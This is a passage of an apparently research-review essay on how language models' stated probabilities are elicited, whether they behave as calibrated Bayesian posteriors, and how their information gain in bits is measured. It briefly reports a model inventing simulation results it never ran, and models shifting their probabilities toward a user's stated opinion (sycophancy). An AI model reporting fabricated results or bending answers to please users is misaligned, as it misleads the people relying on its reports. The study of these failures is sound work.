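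Whether token probabilities are better than written percentages depends on the target, even though token probabilities come from the model's own computation. For the spread of opinion in a population, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that token probabilities concentrate on a few answers far more than people's answers do, and that written distributions come closer. In other tasks the choice matters less. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on 191 graduate-level science questions with Llama 3.3 70B and on 30 with GPT-5.2. Both methods showed similar trends, but the token-level estimates varied more and were somewhat offset. This result is mixed for claimed information, because an offset changes the number of bits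 even if the trend stays the same.

### Sampling many answers

Sampling also needs only text access, and it works for open questions without a preset list of answers. The researcher asks the same question repeatedly at a temperature above zero, groups replies that mean the same thing, and takes each group's share of the replies as the probability that the model would give that answer.

The answers a model chooses can be distributed very differently from the probabilities it states for them. Someone who gives one horse a 60% chance of winning and another 40% will bet on the first every time, and a count of the bets would suggest certainty. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports a similar difference in models that choose travel destinations. Their repeated single choices were concentrated on a few destinations, while the distributions they wrote were spread out. Jensen-Shannon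 divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1. The divergence between the choices and the written distributions was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and still 0.61 at a temperature of 1.

Sampling does work very well when base models, which are trained only to predict text, answer questions directly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) covers base models and models with post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and were tested on four sets of questions. Nearly all of the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or two or in a sentence. Models could lose this calibration after post-training or when they reasoned before answering. On mathematics problems, base models that were calibrated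 when they answered at once became poorly calibrated when they worked through the problem first. The models that most people use have had post-training and often reason at length, so they may not be well calibrated.

Sampling also takes many calls. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* estimates each probability from five samples per question, so every estimate is a multiple of 20%. If a model would answer yes exactly half the time, five samples can still split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance. The divergence from 50%, averaged over all possible splits, is 0.168 bits, which is more than the 0.119 bits in a note that is right 70% of the time.

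### Whether models can describe their own answers

The choice between the written distribution and the sampled one wouldn't matter much if they agreed. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can summarise in words the range of answers it would give if asked many times. A good summary might give one answer 70% confidence and list two others as possible.

A summary is scored by sampling 50 answers from the model and hiding a word in a further answer. A second model then guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary carries the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses should have the same probabilities, so the score is the average distance between them, and lower is better. The score picks up fine differences. In 93% of cases, a good summary scored better than one that left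 out some of the possibilities and details. The score also agreed with the majority judgement of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other.

They then tested 20 open models, most released in 2024 and 2025, on 3,000 factual questions. The baseline was each model's ordinary single answer, with no mention of alternatives.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Prompted to list possibilities | Reasons first, then lists them | Summarises 20 of its own sampled answers |
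|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Scores are in thousandths. In these models, asking for a summary worsened the scores, and reasoning worsened them further. Across all 20 models, a few scores improved on the baseline by a point or two, which Kirchhof and colleagues don't count as success. Fine-tuning on good summaries helped on the training questions but not on new ones. Only the last method, which shows the model its own sampled answers, worked reliably.

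Qwen 2.5 72B's reasoned summaries reflect the model's actual uncertainty, but only weakly. Kirchhof and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the sampled answers agreed and by whether the summary mentioned more than one possibility. The summary offered alternatives in about 85% of cases when the samples differed, and in about two thirds of cases when they all agreed.

These results count against using a stated posterior to describe what the model would answer. They are less clearly a problem for measuring information, which requires the probabilities to agree with the world. A model could misdescribe how it tends to answer and still state well-calibrated probabilities. The same experiments hint at this, since a judging model found the correct answer in 71.3% of the ordinary answers and 74.1% of the reasoned summaries. The results do rule out treating the elicitation methods as interchangeable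 measurements of a single underlying belief.

### Phrase probabilities as an instrument to be calibrated

Dixon takes that conclusion seriously and treats a model's probabilities for phrases as readings from an instrument that may not measure the quantity of interest. In the opening example, a model reads a patient's record and can reply "urgent review", "immediate escalation" or "routine follow-up". The model assigns these phrases probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 under one prompt, and 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the three phrases is 0.127 bits for the first prompt and 0.063 bits for the second. But the first two phrases mean the same thing. Grouping them gives probabilities of 0.60 for urgent and 0.40 for routine under both prompts, and the divergence from a uniform distribution over the two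 meanings is then 0.029 bits for each.

The grouped probability of 0.60 is not itself a posterior, so Dixon fits a mapping from the grouped probabilities to known posteriors on one set of cases and tests it on another. A companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), adds that if two different posteriors lead the model to the same phrase probabilities, no fitted mapping can determine from those probabilities which posterior was the right one.

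Two experiments apply this idea. In the first, a model read 200 short market commentaries compiled from Federal Reserve data and classified each as risk-on, mixed, risk-off or unsure. Classifications from phrase probabilities agreed with a manually audited reference in 88.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% for classifications from the percentages that the same model wrote down. The phrase probabilities also did better on two standard scores for whole distributions. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is 1 to 13 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. The reference consists of human judgements, so these accuracy figures don't measure agreement with what markets did.

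The second experiment used two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and invented scenarios with three possible states, for which Dixon could calculate the exact posterior. With a mapping fitted on 240 scenarios, the estimates for 100 new ones were close to the exact posteriors, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.04. The mapping raised the correlation between the entropy of the phrase probabilities and the entropy of the exact posterior from essentially zero (r ≈ −0.001) to 0.742.

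This near-zero correlation matters for claimed information because the KL divergence of a report from a uniform reference prior over K answers is log₂K minus the report's entropy. In these scenarios, the divergence computed from raw phrase probabilities would therefore have been almost useless for identifying which signals were more informative.

Dixon also varied the presentation. Paraphrases with the same information left the estimate within a preset margin in 94% of trials for one model and in all trials for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states lowered these figures to 71% and 81%. Contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction almost every time, so the stability under paraphrase doesn't come from ignoring the text. But a researcher who measures the prior with one layout and the posterior with another would count some of the effect of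 layout as information.

### Why noise adds bits

Random errors in a stated posterior don't cancel over many cases the way most measurement errors at least partly do, because KL divergence can't be negative and an error in either direction raises it.

Suppose yes is the answer half the time, and a model reports 40% or 60% for yes at random, regardless of its signals. Each report diverges from the base rate by 1 − h(0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits, so the average divergence is also 0.029 bits, even though the model has extracted no information from the signals. The average report is 50%, and its divergence from the base rate is zero.

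The general rule follows from a short calculation. Let Q be a report that varies, let q̄ be its average, and write E for the average over reports. Then insert q̄ into the log ratio and split it:

E D(Q‖π) = E Σ Q(y) log₂ [Q(y) / q̄(y)] + E Σ Q(y) log₂ [q̄(y) / π(y)]

= E D(Q‖q̄) + D(q̄‖π)

The logarithm in the second sum is the same for every report, so averaging only replaces the weight Q(y) with q̄(y). The term E D(Q‖q̄) is zero if all the reports are identical and positive otherwise. The average divergence of the reports is therefore at least the divergence of the average report, which means that KL divergence is convex in its first argument.

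If all the reports come from the same signal, E D(Q‖q̄) is what the noise contributes. For a yes/no target and small noise with standard deviation σ around an average report m, it comes to about

σ² / (2 ln 2 · m(1 − m)) bits.

Noise that moves a model's stated probability between 92% and 98% (m = 0.95) thus adds about five times as much to the total as noise that moves it between 47% and 53% (m = 0.5).

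The earlier bound still holds for a calibrated model, whose stated probabilities can't imply more information than the signal and the model's memory contain. The model that outputs 40% or 60% at random is not calibrated, since the answer is yes half the time after either output.

One remedy is to ask the model about the same signal several times and average its reports before computing the divergence. With ten reports per signal, the figure in the example falls from 0.029 bits to about 0.003. Averaging the ten divergences instead would leave it at 0.029.

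Averaging can also discard information along with the randomness, and make a calibrated model underconfident. For example, a model might read the 70% note correctly half the time and otherwise ignore it and report 50%. Its individual reports are perfectly calibrated and imply 0.059 bits on average, while the notes carry 0.119 bits. After a note that points to yes, its average report is 60%, when the correct figure is 70%, and the averaged reports imply only 0.029 bits.

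Averaging the answers to repeats of an identical prompt also can't remove an error that occurs every time. In Dixon's scenarios, variation between repeats made up only 1.8% of the squared error for one model and 0.7% for the other, so the errors were stable and averaging the repeats would have reduced them very little. Both models ran at deterministic settings, which keeps such variation low.

Sampling answers across paraphrases of a question seems better than sampling repeatedly from a single wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the two and found that paraphrasing gave better calibration without a loss of accuracy. Raising the temperature also improved calibration but reduced accuracy. The tests used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and would be worth repeating on a newer model.

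### What the reference prior adds

The same identity settles what happens when the reference prior changes. This time let Q range over the reports for all the signals in a study, each weighted by how often it occurs, so that q̄ is the model's average report overall:

claimed information = E D(Q‖q̄) + D(q̄‖π)

The first term measures how much the reports differ from signal to signal. The second is a fixed gap between the average report and the reference prior, and it would remain even if every signal were blank.

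Suppose the answer to 90% of the questions is yes, and a model reports a 90% probability of yes whatever text it reads. The first term is zero because the reports never vary. If the reference is the base rate, the second term is also zero. If the reference is uniform, the second term is 1 − h(0.9) ≈ 0.531 bits, which is as much information as a researcher would attribute to a note that is right 90% of the time on a question where yes and no are equally likely. The model then appears to have learned about half a bit from each text, although it only repeated the base rate.

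Another weakness of a uniform reference is that it depends on the list of answers. If a researcher adds two absurd options to a yes/no question, a model that assigns probability 1/2 each to yes and no has a KL divergence of 1 bit from the uniform reference.

Base rates avoid this, but they require outcomes, or at least good statistics on similar cases. They also work properly only if the model's average reported probability matches them. If a model always reports 70% when the base rate is 90%, the KL divergence of its report from the base rate is 0.222 bits, all of which is error.

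The remaining option is to ask the model for its own prior by putting the question without the signal. This takes one more prompt and gives each question its own prior, which matters when the questions differ. If a set of questions about rain includes both a desert and a wet coast, using a single base rate counts what the place name already reveals as information from the weather report. A self-stated prior also accounts for answers that the model had memorised. For the model that gave the right answer a probability of 99% before it read a coin-toss note, the claimed information was 0.919 bits relative to the base rate, but it is zero relative to the model's own prior.

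The table below gives the claimed information of three readers, in bits, for each choice of reference prior. It uses the earlier case in which the base rate is 90%, the note is right 70% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.044 bits.

| Reader | Uniform | Base rate | Reader's own prior | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the note and always says 90% | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts from 90% and applies Bayes' rule | 0.575 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
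| Starts from 50% and applies Bayes' rule | 0.119 | 0.653 | 0.119 | 0.107 |

Every reference except the uniform one gives the right answer for the reader who starts from 90%, but none does for the reader who starts from 50%. The base rate, which Lindley's identity requires, gives the worst result for this second reader, whose posteriors are wrong as well as the prior. No choice of reference can correct those posteriors. The average report always gives the lowest figure, because it makes the second term zero, and it requires no outcomes. It is a sensible default for a cautious researcher, although it still counts changes in the reports that happen for bad reasons as information.

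### When the prior itself is wrong

Experiments in psychology can also start from a flat prior, as the reader who starts from 50% does. In adaptive design, a computer chooses each question to learn as much as possible about some trait of a participant, and it uses a prior over the trait's values to predict how much it will learn. In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023) study what happens when that prior doesn't match the population, and they call such a prior misinformative. Most priors that statisticians call uninformative are misinformative in this sense, because a flat prior matches the population only if all values of the trait are equally common, which is usually false.

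Sloman and colleagues split the average divergence into three parts. Write p(x) for how often each signal really occurs and p₁(x) for how often it would occur if the prior were right. For a reader who knows how reliable the signals are and updates correctly from a wrong prior,

average divergence = H(X) + D(p(x)‖p₁(x)) + Σ p(x) q(y|x) log₂ p(x|y)

They call these response variability, surprisal and hindsight. Response variability is the entropy of the signals. Surprisal measures how far the actual signals diverge from what the reader expected under the prior. Hindsight, which is always zero or negative, measures how well the reader's posterior explains the signals afterwards.

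In the example with the 90% base rate, notes point to yes 66% of the time, but the reader who starts from 50% expects them to do so half the time. For that reader, the three parts are 0.925, 0.075 and −0.881 bits, which add up to 0.119. For the reader who starts from 90%, they are 0.925, 0 and −0.881 bits, which add up to 0.044. The 0.075-bit difference is all surprisal, so the reader with the worse prior seems to learn more from the same notes because there is more to correct.

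A wrong prior can make the figure too low as well as too high. Sloman and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test whose designers expect test-takers of average ability. The average divergence is much higher than the prior predicts if the test-takers are weaker than expected, and much lower if they are stronger. In their simulations, adaptive design estimated a trait faster than a fixed set of questions, even with a misinformative prior. But when the aim was to choose between models of behaviour, such a prior could favour the wrong model, and adaptive design made this worse.

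### How good are the priors that models state?

Using a model's self-stated prior makes sense only if models state reasonable priors. Renda, Ross and Andreas tested whether they do in *OPENESTIMATE*, using 178 quantities that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. They calculated the true values from public health, labour and finance data, and asked six models from 2024 and 2025 for a probability distribution over each value.

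To put the results on a common scale, they compared the centre of each distribution with an estimate from a few randomly drawn people, jobs or companies. On average, the models' priors were about as accurate as an estimate from five such draws. The prior from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was closer to the truth than a five-draw estimate for 74% of the health quantities, 51% of those in finance and 37% of those in labour. Combining the prior with five draws beat combining a flat prior with the same draws about 70% of the time in every field, so the priors contain usable knowledge.

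The models also systematically overestimated in all three fields, and how well their stated uncertainty matched their errors depended on the field. Renda and colleagues asked for the parameters of a distribution, for its percentiles, and for a mean and standard deviation, but the choice made little difference. When a prior is regularly too high, any accurate text will lower the model's estimate, and claimed information will include this correction of the model's bias as though it were information in the text.

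A model may also state a prior that differs from the one it uses. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Expert Prior Elicitation in Predictive Modelling*, examined this in GPT-3.5-turbo, with a method they later named AutoElicit. They asked the model how strongly each of several features, such as a patient's age or a blood value, should count in a simple formula for predicting an illness, and how uncertain it was. They repeated this with 100 rewordings of the task and combined the replies into one prior. With few training cases, formulas that started from this prior were often more accurate than those that started from an uninformative one. For predicting urinary tract infections from a private dataset that the model can't have seen in training, using the model's prior reduced the number of labelled cases needed to reach the same accuracy by 55%.

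Capstick and colleagues also had the model make predictions directly, and used these to infer the weights it seemed to be using. Across five medical data sets, the stated prior and the recovered one differed by between 0.15 and 0.39, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The recovery assumes that the model's predictions follow a simple linear formula, which is only roughly true, and the model is old. But the two distributions were visibly different, and the recovered one was often centred near zero, as if the model made little use of the knowledge it had stated.

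A stated prior can therefore be useful for prediction and still be the wrong baseline for measuring how much a text changed the model's probabilities, because part of the divergence may come from eliciting the prior and the posterior in different ways. In the family question, taking the token probabilities as the prior and the written percentages as the posterior would give a divergence of 0.279 bits, even though the model had read nothing in between. Using the same method, wording and layout for both distributions removes the most obvious part of this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the model gets from one to the other by anything like Bayes' rule.

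## Whether stated probabilities behave as Bayesian posteriors

Calling a model's second report a posterior means that Bayes' rule connects it with the first. We can test whether the model's probabilities obey the axioms of probability, and whether they change as Bayes' rule requires, given the prior and the likelihoods (the probability of the evidence if a particular answer is true) that the model itself states. We can also test whether they match the exact posterior when that can be calculated. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Reports that obey the axioms and Bayes' rule are coherent, but they can still be badly wrong about the world.

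In the running example, the answer is yes half the time and each note is right 70% of the time. A reader who believes the notes are right 95% of the time starts at 50%, moves to 95% after a note that points to yes, and moves to 5% after a note that points to no. These probabilities satisfy every axiom, follow from Bayes' rule and average to the prior. But the information computed from them is 1 − h(0.95) ≈ 0.714 bits, six times the 0.119 bits that the notes carry.

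A calibrated reporter can also contradict itself. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each day's forecast is right 70% of the time, whether it predicts rain or dry weather. If asked whether it will rain, the reporter ignores the forecast and says 50%. If asked whether it will stay dry, it uses the forecast and says 70% or 30%. Both sets of answers match the actual frequencies, so both are calibrated. But on a day with a dry forecast, the reporter gives 50% to rain and 70% to no rain, which add up to 120%. Its answers about rain imply that the forecast carries 0 bits of information about the weather, while its answers about dry weather imply 0.119 bits.

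Average divergence can be read as information only if the model's stated probabilities are calibrated, and coherence doesn't guarantee calibration. Coherence tests are still useful because they don't require known outcomes. Exact posteriors always pass them, so a model that fails is not stating exact posteriors.

### Answers to related questions

The simplest tests compare a model's answers to questions that logic connects. Write q(A) for the probability that the model states for event A. Then

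q(A) + q(not A) = 1 (normalisation)

q(A) ≤ q(B) if A can't happen without B (monotonicity)

q(A) = q(A′) if A and A′ describe the same event (extensionality)

A reporter who breaks one of these rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the reporter's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% chance to a non-Democrat winning. At those prices, a pair of bets that each pay $1 if they win would cost $1.05 and return exactly $1, since only one of them can win.

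The pair comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors*, which reports ten such scenarios for each rule, built from real forecasting questions. Gemini, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B each had to answer with a single number between 0 and 1. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 60% probability to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but 80% to it controlling at least 75%. It gave 3% to at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% when the question said "four figures" instead.

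These counts are harsh because any deviation is a violation. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some contradictions may only reflect random variation between replies. In one supposedly equivalent pair, one question is whether courts will "block" a set of postal rules and the other is whether they will "strike down" the same rules, which are different things in law.

When the related questions came in one chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, violations fell to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma. So these models can apply the rules of probability. But a model that has just answered 35% can get a coherent probability for the opposite outcome by subtracting from 100%, which doesn't make the 35% any better founded.

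When a model gives contradictory answers in separate chats, the difference can be mistaken for information gained. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not, which implies a 12% chance that it would. Relative to a uniform prior, the first answer has a KL divergence of 0.066 bits and the second 0.471 bits. If a researcher used the first answer as the prior and the second as the posterior, the divergence would be 0.199 bits, although the model had read no evidence in between.

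### The expected posterior and the prior

A coherent reporter can't expect evidence to move a probability in a known direction. If you are sure that tomorrow's news will make you more confident, you should be more confident already. The law of total probability makes this exact:

Σₓ q(x) q(y|x) = q(y)

Here q(x) is the probability the model itself gives to receiving signal x. The expected posterior equals the prior. A sequence of probabilities with this property at every step is called a martingale, which means its expected future value always equals its present value.

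A model might say 50% before reading a review, 80% after a good review and 60% after a bad one. These numbers are incoherent however likely the model thinks each kind of review is, because its probability rises in either case. If the two kinds are equally common, the claimed information relative to the model's own prior is 0.154 bits. The shift in the average report from 50% to 70%, which is the fixed gap in the earlier decomposition, accounts for 0.119 bits. Only the remaining 0.035 bits come from the difference between the model's reports after good and bad reviews.

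As with the subjective measure, the weights must be the model's own probabilities for the signals, not the signals' frequencies in the researcher's sample. The model's probabilities are hard to obtain when the signals are long texts.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoid this problem by letting the model generate the signals. They have it answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and read the probability of each option from the token probabilities. If θₙ is the distribution over the options after n answers, the martingale condition is

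E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ

for every k. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Earlier work by Falck and colleagues had found violations in artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues regard the violation in ordinary question answering as largely temporary, though they point out that a steady average is only a minimum requirement for a martingale.

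Adding five answers that the model had given independently beforehand removed most of the drift but did not reliably improve calibration. The calibration error fell from 0.176 to 0.128 on one set of questions but rose from 0.127 to 0.197 on another. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the martingale property as necessary for valid Bayesian inference but not enough to ensure calibration.

A model can meet this condition without gaining any information about which answer is right. Suppose a model picks A or B with equal probability and then repeats its first answer forever. Its probability of A moves from 50% to either 0% or 100%, equally often, so the expected value stays at 50% and the model meets the condition. The divergence is a full bit, but that bit comes entirely from the model's own randomly chosen first answer and only helps predict what the model will answer next.

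### Rebuilding the posterior from the model's own numbers

Another approach is to ask a model for all the ingredients of Bayes' rule and do the calculation for it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask for a prior q(A), for the probability of the evidence E if A is true and if it is false, and for a posterior. They then compare the stated posterior with

q*(A|E) = q(E|A) q(A) / [q(E|A) q(A) + q(E|not A) (1 − q(A))]

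For example, if a model gives A a prior of 40%, and gives the evidence a probability of 60% if A is true and 20% if A is false, its posterior should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12) ≈ 67%. If its stated posterior is 90%, the KL divergence of that posterior from the prior is 0.794 bits, instead of the 0.209 bits implied by its stated prior and likelihoods.

The tests covered six models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on how conversations end, whether actions are moral and whether behaviour is acceptable in a given culture. When the models stated percentages, the root-mean-square gap between the stated and rebuilt posteriors ranged from 0.197 for GPT-4o mini to 0.454 for Mistral 7B, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt instead asked how many times out of ten the model would call the outcome true, the gap grew for five of the six models and more than doubled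 for GPT-4o mini, to 0.420.

The gap doesn't show which of the four numbers is wrong. A model may update sensibly on a text and still be bad at estimating how probable that text would be if the outcome were false, which is a strange question to ask about most texts.

This work mainly aimed to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A person's opinion can be evidence, so some movement towards it may be rational. To control for this, Atwell and colleagues compared prompts in which a named stranger predicts the outcome with otherwise identical prompts in which the user does. Switching from the stranger to the user raised the natural log odds of the outcome in all six models, by between 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.163 for Llama 3.2 1B. Starting from 50%, these shifts give probabilities of about 52% and 76%. The resulting divergences are 0.001 and 0.21 bits, so for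 Llama 3.2 1B the switch would count as more informative than a note that is right 70% of the time.

Pressure from the user sometimes made the stated probabilities look more Bayesian. When GPT-4o mini had updated too little, the user's opinion pushed it towards the rebuilt posterior and reduced its error by 0.104. Atwell and colleagues describe this as one distortion compensating for another, and rightly don't count it as better reasoning.

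Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, also use the model's own numbers, but take them from token probabilities. A model reads a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers", and the question is how this changes the probability that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. For two possible answers c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires these two quantities to be equal:

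expected update = log [q(x|c₁) / q(x|c₂)]

observed update = log [q(c₁|x) / q(c₂|x)] − log [q(c₁) / q(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and expected updates over 6,460 cases in ten categories. Two other measures are the gradient, which is how much the observed update grows for each unit of expected update, and how often the two updates have the same direction.

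Each row of the table goes from a smaller to a larger model in the same family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

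The coefficient rises with model size in almost every case, and its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count is 0.906 across all the models tested. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it ignores scale, as does the ranking test that Woodrow and Piech used. A model whose updates in log odds were all twice the correct size would still score 1, but it would state 84% when the note justified 70%, which would imply 0.377 bits of information instead of 0.119.

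The gradients show the opposite error, because every model's probabilities moved less than its own likelihoods implied. A reader with Qwen's gradient of 0.482 would go from 50% to only 60% after a 70% note, and the claimed information would fall to about 0.029 bits, a quarter of the correct amount. For small updates, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so halving the update cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

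The models may not actually under-update this much. The gradient was lowest where the model assigned a very low probability to the wording of the evidence, and Imran and colleagues leave the cause open. Noise may contribute, since random errors in the expected updates flatten the gradient even if the observed updates are right.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* extends the comparison to long chains of evidence in games of 20 Questions about animals. The model rates how well each candidate animal fits all the answers so far, and its posterior is these ratings scaled to add up to one. The reference posterior comes from multiplying the model's own probabilities for the individual answers. Without reasoning, all five open models tested were far from their reference after a few questions. With reasoning, the three newer models came closer, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.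 But the runs without reasoning used token probabilities, while the runs with reasoning used numbers the models stated, so the change of method may account for some of the improvement.

### Advice from another model

Bayes' rule is easier to apply when the prompt says how reliable the evidence is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belongs to a given city. They then showed each model an answer from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and controlled whether the two answers agreed. They measured confidence from token probabilities, rescaled to match the main model's accuracy on its first answers.

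An ideal observer combines the model's initial confidence with the adviser's accuracy. If the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its own first answer, its updates after disagreement averaged 2.58 times the ideal size, while its updates after agreement were close to ideal, at 1.095 times. In the example, an update 2.58 times too large would take the model from 80% to 37%. The divergence from the prior would then be 0.64 bits instead of 0.11, so the overreaction would make the same advice appear about six times as informative.

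An adviser with 50% accuracy on a question with two options gives no information, yet Gemma switched its answer in more than half of such cases if its initial confidence was below 0.77. It also sometimes switched without any advice, because of random sampling and the changed prompt. But without advice, its final confidence agreed almost perfectly with the ideal on average, so the format of the experiment is unlikely to explain the effect of uninformative advice.

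Seeing its own first answer had the reverse effect, raising the model's confidence by about 0.21 even without any advice. If a model goes from 70% to 91% in this way, the divergence is 0.19 bits, although the model has again received no evidence.

This complicates measuring a prior and a posterior. Asking for both in one chat makes the reports more consistent with each other, as the Dutch book tests showed, but it may lead the model to stick to its first reply. Using separate chats avoids that problem but allows the two reports to contradict each other. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model an answer it had chosen rather than a probability it had stated, so the size of the problem for stated priors is unknown.

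### Counting the same evidence twice

Different sources often repeat the same evidence. Five newspapers may print the same agency report, and a reader who treats them as five independent witnesses will be far too confident. With a prior of 50% and a report that is right 65% of the time, the correct posterior after one report is 65%, a divergence of 0.066 bits from the prior. Two more exact copies add nothing. A reader who counts all three as independent cubes the odds of 65 to 35 and gets 86%, a divergence of 0.429 bits. Counting ten copies as independent gives 0.98 bits, so anyone could raise the claimed information of a text by pasting it in repeatedly.

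Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test with an exact posterior for every degree of repetition. Two sources each issue three reports on a hidden yes/no state, and each report is correct 65% of the time. A parameter, δ, sets how strongly the errors in reports from the same source depend on each other, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). The models give a probability after receiving a prompt with these figures, the prior and the source of each report, which is enough to calculate the exact posterior.

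The score is the squared distance between the stated probability q and the exact posterior b. It has a useful link to outcomes. If Y is 1 when the state turns out to be yes and 0 otherwise, then Y has mean b and variance b(1 − b), so

E[(q − Y)²] = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The term b(1 − b) is irreducible uncertainty, and the squared distance is the penalty for stating q instead of b. With b = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the terms are 0.21 and 0.04. But the same score can correspond to very different errors in bits. A report of 0.5 also has a squared distance of 0.04 from 0.7, but relative to a 50% prior it implies an information gain of 0 bits, while a report of 0.9 implies 0.531 bits.

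Shao and colleagues therefore also estimated how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source, with one independent report having a weight of 1. Claude Haiku 5.5, run with thinking mode disabled, showed typical double counting.

| Dependence δ | Exact weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.91 |

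Haiku gives three copies of a report nearly the weight of three independent reports. In the example with a 50% prior, that weight would mean a divergence of about 0.41 bits instead of 0.066. GPT-6 Luna, which ran without reasoning, erred in the other direction. In more than half of its valid answers it repeated the prior from the prompt, which means a divergence of zero. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both with reasoning at low effort, came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one or two of 2,976 cases.

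Telling the models to count each source once, the obvious remedy, helped some and harmed others. It reduced Haiku's squared distance from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were copies. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and so discarded good evidence, which raised their squared distance from almost zero to 0.044.

Opus and Sol were accurate partly because the prompt gave them the parameters of the dependence. With those figures, both models came within 0.001 of the full-information posterior in all 998 cases. In an exploratory follow-up, the prompt described the dependence only in words, and Opus came that close in 319 cases and Sol in 435. An exact match is much harder for anyone without the figures, so the drop can't be attributed to faulty reasoning alone. The follow-up resembles the usual situation of a reader who suspects that two articles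 share a source but has no number for it.

### What reasoning and code change

*From Prompts to Posteriors* directly tests the effect of reasoning. The models have to identify a protein from laboratory results. The proteins, properties and experiments are all invented, so the models can't have memorised anything about them. The prompt supplies a prior and the distribution of each property. In one example with four proteins and a single result, the exact posterior gives 96.7% to one protein and 3.3% to another. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and the exact figures with it. Relative to the uniform prior, its answers imply a gain of 1.06 bits without reasoning and the correct 1.79 bits with it.

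In a harder version, the posterior has no closed formula and must be computed by numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it described one anyway and reported invented results. The last row of the table gives each distribution's divergence from the uniform prior.

| Protein | Reference posterior | Gemini, reasoning only | Gemini, reasoning and code |
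|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |
| Divergence (bits) | 0.06 | 1.21 | 0.08 |

The experiments had provided almost no information, but Gemini's probabilities, based on a simulation it had invented, implied more than one bit. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct program and the error almost disappeared. Some of the remaining difference is probably because the reference posterior is also estimated by simulation. This is a single example, but the average results over 40 runs followed the same pattern.

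### Do models become more Bayesian as they improve?

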